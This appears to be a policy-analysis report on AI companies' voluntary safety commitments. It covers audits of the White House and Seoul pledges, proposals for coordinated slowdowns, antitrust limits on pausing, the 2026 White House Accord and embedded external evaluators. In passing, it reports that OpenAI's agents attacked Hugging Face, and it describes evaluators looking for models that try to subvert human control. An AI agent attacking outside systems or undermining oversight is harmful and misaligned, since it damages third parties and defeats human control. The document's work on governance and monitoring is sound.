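Allowing one absence raises the number of indicators that pass from two to six. Apple is the bottleneck on the four additional indicators, as the only company missing from each. Allowing a second absence adds just one more indicator. Most of the others fail because many companies are missing, so a rule that tolerated one or two absences would not have changed their result.

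The six Forum members did better as a group, all meeting the same 13 of the 30 indicators. If each had a 74% chance of meeting any given indicator, independently of the others, all six would have met only about five in common, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same indicators. But three of the 13 were for belonging to the Forum or a similar body, and four were for marking audio and images, which Anthropic passed by default because it makes neither.

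These joint scores are less reliable than the averages because one missing web page lowers an average by a few points but reduces a joint score to zero. If all sixteen companies had kept a promise, and each had an independent 95% chance of publishing evidence the researchers would accept, the researchers would still have found evidence of full delivery only 44% of the time.

### Which promises depended on the others

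The promise to share information best fits the reading of the pledges as joint commitments. Like incident reporting, it is a threshold promise, so the number of companies that actually contribute matters more than the lowest score. All sixteen companies belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that the consortium passed on sensitive information about risks. Seven companies earned their only point on this commitment by joining the consortium.

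Only seven companies belonged to a body that the researchers credited with sharing information on risks. These were the six Forum members and Stability AI, which had made commitments on child sexual abuse material. Six large developers might be enough to reveal faults that recur across the industry, but the audit can't establish whether they did, because the researchers gave points for Forum membership without seeing what members told each other. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, for agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

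Protecting model weights can also be a weakest-link problem. The promise is parallel from each company's point of view, since its security protects its own models. But a thief who wants any model of a certain ability needs to steal only from the least secure company that has one. Companies without such models shouldn't count, which makes the eleven scores of zero much weaker evidence of a problem. Yet even among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no indicator of weight security was met by all three.

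The harm done when one company fails to mark AI-generated content depends on what the marks are for. If most images are marked, most honest users can still tell where they came from, so one company's absence does limited harm. But somebody who wants to deceive people will pick a generator that doesn't mark its output. Apple's score of zero matters for preventing deception, though even perfect delivery by all sixteen signatories wouldn't have prevented it as long as anyone else offered an unmarked generator. The 92% average also overstates the group's performance, because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed by default, while the rest averaged 84%.

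Red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and public reports are mostly useful even if other companies don't deliver theirs. A flaw found in one model is worth fixing whether or not a rival looks for flaws in its own. The exception is when an official needs results from every company.

The pledge to help address society's greatest challenges clearly does not depend on every signatory delivering. Anthropic scored zero on it, but this did not undo Google's work on health care and energy. Research on societal risks is closer to a best-of rule, in which the strongest contribution determines the result.

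Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments give each company duties suited to its business, specify what evidence would count as delivery, and require public reports, for example six months after signing. They point to the 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. This advice is even more important when every signatory must deliver, because asking a company to guard frontier models it doesn't have either creates a permanent failure or forces the auditor to invent a default, as happened with Palantir.

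### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, were easier for outsiders to check than the White House commitments. The first sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments.

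Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure and control severe risks from its models. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the framework would name the thresholds at which the company itself would consider a risk intolerable. A company that couldn't keep a model below those thresholds would not develop or deploy it. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

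The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for responsible AI development, took 10 February 2025 as the deadline. Nine days later it announced that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. The grades reflect a campaigning group's judgment of what a good framework should contain, so they are weaker evidence than whether a company published one.

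METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, kept a list of published frameworks. The first sixteen signatories had the following status when METR published *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| A draft framework | xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) |
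| No framework | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the sixteen signatories, or 63%, had published frameworks. If each signatory independently had that chance of delivering, an agreement that needed all sixteen would succeed about once in 1,800 attempts. All six Forum members had published, however, so a smaller agreement requiring a framework from each of them would have succeeded, at least on paper.

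The delivery rate fell when four more companies joined. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Midas Project's deadline. Only one of the four, the start-up Magic, had a framework on METR's list, bringing the total to eleven of twenty signatories, or 55%. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies.

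*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post written on the Effective Altruism Forum at the time of the summit, mentions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks of this kind. It also complains that almost nobody paid attention to what the frameworks said or whether the companies followed them. If so, a company could gain most of the reputational benefit by publishing any framework at all.

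Publishing a framework is a parallel promise, since each framework governs its own company's models. The underlying promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high is closer to a weakest-link promise, because the public is exposed to whichever company sets the loosest threshold. The Seoul signatories each set their own threshold without adopting a common minimum, so a company with a strict threshold could lose customers without making any other company's threshold stricter.

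Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 27 nations and the EU would also set red lines for AI risk, and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, called international agreement on them vital. This gave both sides a possible excuse for delay, since companies could leave their thresholds vague until governments had agreed on theirs, and governments could wait to see which thresholds the companies found workable.

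### Did one company's delay cause another's?

Neither Wang and colleagues nor the Midas Project tested whether companies held back because other companies had. Mistral AI may have published nothing because Zhipu hadn't, because its staff were busy, or because it never meant to, and its entry in an audit would be blank in each case.

Publication dates alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether companies were copying each other. Copying could cause a rush of frameworks just before the summit, but so would a shared deadline, even if no company looked at its rivals.

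Wang and colleagues' scores are even harder to use for this purpose because they describe a single moment. Companies often failed on the same indicators, but vague wording or expensive requirements could explain that without any company reacting to another. The scores also include no record of a company blaming a partner. Most of the promises gave companies little opportunity to do so, since each company could keep them on its own. Adobe, for example, could red-team its own image generator even if IBM was late in meeting its commitments.

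To detect a chain of delays, an auditor would need to know when each company was ready, what it was still waiting for, and when it learned that another had fallen behind. An event that directly delayed only one signatory, such as a lawsuit, would be especially useful, because if the others then slowed down too, that would be evidence that the first delay had spread.

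## Promises to slow AI development if rivals do too

In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies began to discuss slowing development across the industry. Unlike most of the audited pledges, this is something no company can deliver alone. A company can promise to slow down regardless of what its rivals do, promise to slow down if they do too, or ask a government to slow everyone. Only the first of these obliges it to act immediately.

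### Rules that loosen when rivals do less

Some safety rules allow a company to do less when its rivals do less. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), which governs how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has such provisions, as do the corresponding frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mengesha gives the example of a required safeguard that Anthropic may lower once another developer has passed the same threshold without it. These conditional clauses release a company from a duty rather than create one.

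A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards to match a rival's is sound for one company. If a rival already sells a model that can help someone build a weapon, refusing to sell a similar one protects few people. The clause is riskier when a whole group adopts it. Suppose six companies hold their safeguards at level 10, and each may drop to the level of its least careful rival. If one falls to 4, the other five may follow, and if that company later returns to 10, the clause gives the others no reason to do the same. Each of the five could also truthfully blame the company that dropped first.

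In its Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. This commitment depended on a rival getting ahead rather than on rivals slowing down. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named nobody in the Charter to judge whether a rival qualifies. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that developers might collectively limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, under an agreement backed by a new international body, but it did not promise to limit its own growth if others accepted the proposal.

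### From a conditional statement to a delay

The closest thing to a conditional commitment is a non-binding statement in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and offered to help build systems for verifying that developers had done so. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

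In late July, more than 1,100 people signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief, they included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They argued that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. They signed as individuals, so the letter did not bind their employers. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down", as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

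Amodei set out a plan in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and called on governments to require it of others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
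3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four ascending levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let outsiders watch it. It had not yet promised to slow down. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The offer to admit evaluators is credible because they cost Anthropic money and reduce its confidentiality, while the other two steps are demands on competitors and states.

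According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

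Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to admit evaluators too. In a longer reply quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies could begin without waiting for new laws. OpenAI was already writing safety cases (explicit arguments that a system is safe enough) before large training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. OpenAI adopted this measure unilaterally, but without a target for how much it would slow down.

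By early November, the Washington Post had noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still releasing advanced models, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Releases are weak evidence of the pace of development, since a company may have finished training a model before it endorsed a slowdown.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to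 safety and security, while smaller-scale research continued.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented these measures as first steps towards a law that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Neither the measures nor the request to government for such a law depends on what rivals do.

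The six-week delay would slow AI development only slightly, but it would be a larger concession to competitors. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working at twice last year's speed could stop completely for six weeks and still make 77% more progress than it did last year (2 × 46/52). But Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

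The effect of the 14-day rule depends on how often Anthropic trains frontier models. It released new ones on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it trained one that often, the newest model would be off-limits for capabilities research 29% of the time. Researchers could use the previous model in the meantime, so they would lose only the advantage of the new one.

A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and a rule requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They added that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing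 whether other companies applied comparable standards. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore each slowed some work in the autumn, but neither had made its pause conditional on the other's.

OpenAI's proposal contains no promise to slow down if Anthropic does. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would "matter a lot". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI relies on standards agreed between companies, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide.

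### What the condition leaves open

| | Anthropic's June statement | Anthropic's November delay | OpenAI's November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | Developers "at or near the frontier", in several countries | Anthropic | Every frontier developer |
| Evidence | Verification systems that nobody has built | Anthropic's own dates | Perplexity, with other evaluations |
| Who starts | Unstated | Anthropic | Unstated |
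| What ends it | Unstated | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety work | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold |

Whether the June condition is met could depend on what "near" means. Amodei estimates that American companies are at most six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Defining "near" as within three months would cover a few American developers, while extending it to a year would also include Chinese ones. If three American companies each had a 90% chance of slowing down, and Chinese developers, acting together, had a 30% chance, the condition would have a 73% chance of being met under the narrow reading and 22% under the broad one. Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need developers in several countries, which favours the broad reading.

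Anthropic also set a demanding standard of proof. It distinguished verifying a pause from merely detecting violations, and wrote that even detection would be much harder than with other technologies because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The New Indian Express compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. If rivals are typically three months apart and one company trains undetected for three months while the others pause completely, it gains as much ground as the typical lead.

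A slowdown is harder to verify than a pause, because an assessor needs to know how fast a company would otherwise have gone. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI's suggested measure, perplexity, is a partial answer. It measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options.

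However, companies cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose one model reads a passage as 1,000 pieces and has a perplexity of 10. Another model that predicts the whole passage equally well, but reads it as 1,250 pieces, has a perplexity of 6.3 (10^0.8). A common limit would need a common text and a correction for the number of pieces. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

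The June statement does not specify which company should slow down first. If each waits for verified restraint from the others, they are in what the theory of delay calls a war of attrition, where each party holds out in the hope that another will act first. A common start date would be the simplest solution.

Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Without an adjudicator, a false alarm could end the pause. Suppose six companies pause for six months, each may restart if another does, and each has a 2% chance per month of being wrongly reported as restarting. The chance of at least one false report over the six months is then 52%.

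### Why agreement in words need not start a slowdown

If every frontier developer adopted the June statement word for word, they could all keep developing AI at full speed without breaking it. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's matching promises have the same problem, because they hold both when everyone delivers and when nobody does.

Whether a slowdown spreads depends on how many others each company needs to see slow down first. Suppose six companies require 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others. The company that requires none slows down, which is enough for the company that requires one, and so on until all six have slowed. If the company that requires one other instead required two, only the first company would slow down. Anthropic's November delay put it in the position of the company that requires none. The slowdown could spread only if at least one rival were willing to follow a single company, and OpenAI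 did not offer to do so in its proposal that day.

The September endorsements were weak evidence of willingness to follow. Musk's, as Il Foglio notes, was three words long, and a company that meant to keep racing could have offered the same endorsement just as readily. Signatures also achieved little in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that tens of thousands of people signed it and no laboratory paused.

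Whether better verification would be enough depends on what the companies want. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In some cases both pause or both race. In others, both would like to pause but each fears that the other won't, and this is where verification should help most. In still others, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Verification would reveal that the laggard was racing but wouldn't remove its reason to do so.

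### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett worked out a more complete arrangement three years before Anthropic's statement. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, tie the pause to tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside organisations, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to those it has already released, and holds back related research.
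3. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models. The news can come from the developer directly, from a public announcement, or through a third party such as a shared auditor.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

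The scheme supplies much of what the June statement lacks. A failed test determines when the pause begins and which company stops first, so nobody has to volunteer. Developers also have less reason to hide a failure, because their rivals must stop too and can't use the pause to overtake them. That protection disappears if rivals don't comply, and Alaga and Schuett expect some developers not to run the tests at all. They suggest protecting whistleblowers or giving an outside body the right to inspect documents and interview staff.

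Alaga and Schuett leave the hardest definitions open, including what counts as failing and which models are similar. A narrow definition of similarity would let rivals continue, while a broad one could halt harmless work. They want the danger threshold to be very high because a pause is intrusive, but they also warn against missing dangerous models. The chance of a mistaken pause grows with the number of tests. If six companies each test four models a year, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous capability, then each year there is a 21% chance of at least one mistaken industry-wide pause.

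Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey measured support for that principle, not willingness to stop because a competitor's model had failed.

### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to pause

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead argues that the legal risk in the United States is greater for versions that commit the companies more firmly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few types of agreement without this analysis, and agreements to restrict output are a standard example. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has this form, since rivals would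 promise one another to halt work on new models and delay releases.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each developer decides for itself |
| Collective agreement | A commitment to the other developers | High |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
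| Legal requirement | A law | Largely gone |

Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement, because they show what the parties owe each other. A company that goes to court can't count on a safety defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from the dangers of price competition. Felstead thinks courts might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

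The government could reduce the antitrust risk of a pause in two ways. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, could explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. Some risk would remain, since federal enforcement decisions don't bind state attorneys general. Congress could instead require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Complying with a law is not a conspiracy, so this would remove most of the antitrust problem, though Felstead considers it the less likely option in the near term.

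Antitrust law also gives a company that never wanted to slow down a respectable excuse not to. Altman weakened that excuse in September when he said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, but he was talking about work a company can do alone, such as safety cases and independent auditing. The antitrust objection is much stronger against a binding agreement on pace, the kind of commitment that would do most to reassure a company afraid of slowing down by itself.

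Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI industry's appeal for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption but wants a narrow one, with conditions that prevent companies from using safety talks to collude on other matters.

### What critics object to, and the replies

*Tech Trenches*, a technology newsletter, called Anthropic's June statement "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The theory supports this criticism, since one signatory's failure to deliver can release all the others from the promise. Anthropic's best reply is that in November it delayed training without waiting for rivals. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, also from *Tech Trenches*, objects that the new promise is open-ended in a different way, because Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough.

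It is also unclear whether Anthropic would still welcome the joint pause it described in June. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi reads this as an objection to pausing without China, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. Rivals would also need to know this before relying on the June statement.

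The newsletter's other main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. A company could invent an early date so that it can announce a delay. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Embedded evaluators could confirm future delays if they have enough access. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that monitoring works in banking because regulators can impose serious penalties, which Anthropic's evaluators can't.

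Many critics suspect that the companies want to protect their position. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing days before the June statement. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would favour established companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

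The suspicion fits a joint slowdown better than Anthropic's own delay. If everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead and needs to spend less to defend it, but a leader that slows down alone loses some of it. Rules can also exempt smaller companies. OpenAI proposed in 2023 that developers of models below a significant capability threshold should need no licences or audits. Amodei responds to the charge of self-regulation by saying that voluntary action is not enough, and that only a law can reach companies unwilling to cooperate. Such a law would solve the problem of holdouts within the United States but would not bind developers in China, where, according to ChinaTalk, companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot are still pressing ahead.

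If American companies slow down without China, they can gain at most as much time as their existing lead. Suppose Chinese developers work at the pace the Americans would have kept without a slowdown. If the Americans lead by six months and halve their pace, the Chinese developers catch up after a year. The Americans do six months' worth of work in that year, so they gain six months. If they stop completely, the Chinese developers catch up in six months, and the Americans again gain six months. Amodei estimates the lead at six to twelve months, so the Americans could gain at most that much time before losing it.

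Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, a slowdown limited to democratic countries would provide a year at best. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, which would allow more time. Amodei wants to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, but in the KU Leuven model a laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when its supply of chips falls. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing may do more than export controls to bring Chinese developers into a slowdown.

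## Shared evaluation and the White House Accord of 2026

Opening a model to outside testers is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing its development, and it doesn't let rivals pull ahead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI), promising to work with outside testers.

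### What the six companies signed

Under the Accord, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that stop them hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
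4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

The word "should" makes this sound like advice. A later passage, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is firmer: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that neither wording has legal force. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

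The auditor also has to assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. Suppose one company intends to monitor every session in which its models use the internet but monitors only 90% of them, while another intends to monitor 10% and does. Read literally, the Accord would have the auditor fault the first company and pass the second, although the first monitors nine times as large a share of its sessions. A common standard would prevent this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

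Most of the four layers are parallel promises. Meta's internal team makes Meta's models safer whether or not Google has one. But the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that outsiders bear some of the risk. A company that any developer's agents might attack is only as safe as the least careful developer allows, so for that company the Accord is closer to a weakest-link promise. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, so the promise doesn't cover every large American developer.

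### The dates set in December

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, 65 days after the signing, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies (with SpaceX representing xAI). CNA (2026) reports the White House's account of what they agreed.

| Due | Step | White House's wording | Who else the company depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "agreed" | Nobody |
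| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | An auditor with free staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" | Nobody |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls | "committed" | Nobody, or the other five |
| 31 January 2027 | Board committee meets to review compliance | "will aim" | Its auditor, if it wants an outside opinion |

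None of these dates had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to judge delivery.

The timetable is a simple form of staged delivery, with the easier steps first and a month between stages, but the companies won't see all of each other's steps. They can check whether their rivals have announced a process, but a company can hire an auditor without naming it, and board committees meet in private. The White House also announced no consequence in January for a company that misses its December steps. That probably matters little while the steps are cheap, since a company saves almost nothing by not forming a team. It would matter more if later stages required companies to hold back a model until an auditor had finished with it.

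The entry for minimum standards has two possible answers because the White House's phrase, "minimum internal standards for internal controls", is ambiguous. If each company writes its own standards, all six can meet the deadline without speaking to each other, but an official still can't compare their results. If they share one standard, they have 59 days from the meeting to negotiate it, and the theory of common minimums suggests that the most reluctant company would set the level.

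The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so an auditor that starts promptly will have to begin with whatever controls are already in place. The first deadline only requires companies to hire an auditor, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December with an evaluator who is busy until March has met it.

Nobody has published a rule for lateness or named the person who would declare a company late. The wording on board committees commits companies only to aim for January, so a company whose committee first meets in February can still have kept its commitment.

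### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the Accord calls for when Amodei and Altman pledged in September to admit embedded evaluators. One argument for embedding evaluators is that outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

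Anthropic's first partner was the consulting company Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work itself for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments.

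METR, the non-profit that had kept the list of published safety frameworks, followed on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, has a narrower brief and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

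METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Competition between the signatories therefore leaves readers to trust METR's judgement where they might have checked it. Under the agreed terms, METR could at least disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence they affected.

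OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

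The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo independently establishes it. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

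Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the Accord. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement leaves out Altman's pledge. The programme may well satisfy the Accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator. A weak joint promise can thus make it easier for a company to retreat from a stronger one that it made alone.

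Amodei is more hopeful about how one company's promise affects another's. He argues that good practices spread through competition for staff, because recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in it. Altman's pledge came on the same day as Anthropic's, which at least fits with companies copying each other, although OpenAI copied the announcement more fully than the access.

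### Earlier attempts at shared testing

Companies have previously been slow to give governments access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several agreed that governments should test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access. Company insiders told Politico they feared setting a precedent that other governments would expect them to follow. This is a version of the first-mover problem in which the disadvantage of going first comes from later requests. In late 2024, the British and American institutes did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

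For its first joint exercise, also in 2024, an international network of such institutes tested a version of Meta's Llama whose weights anyone can download, so no company could delay the work by withholding its model. This method can't be used on the unreleased models that worry governments most.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Each company depended on only one partner to deliver. Because the models were already on the market, the risk to trade secrets was low, but the results came too late to affect their release.

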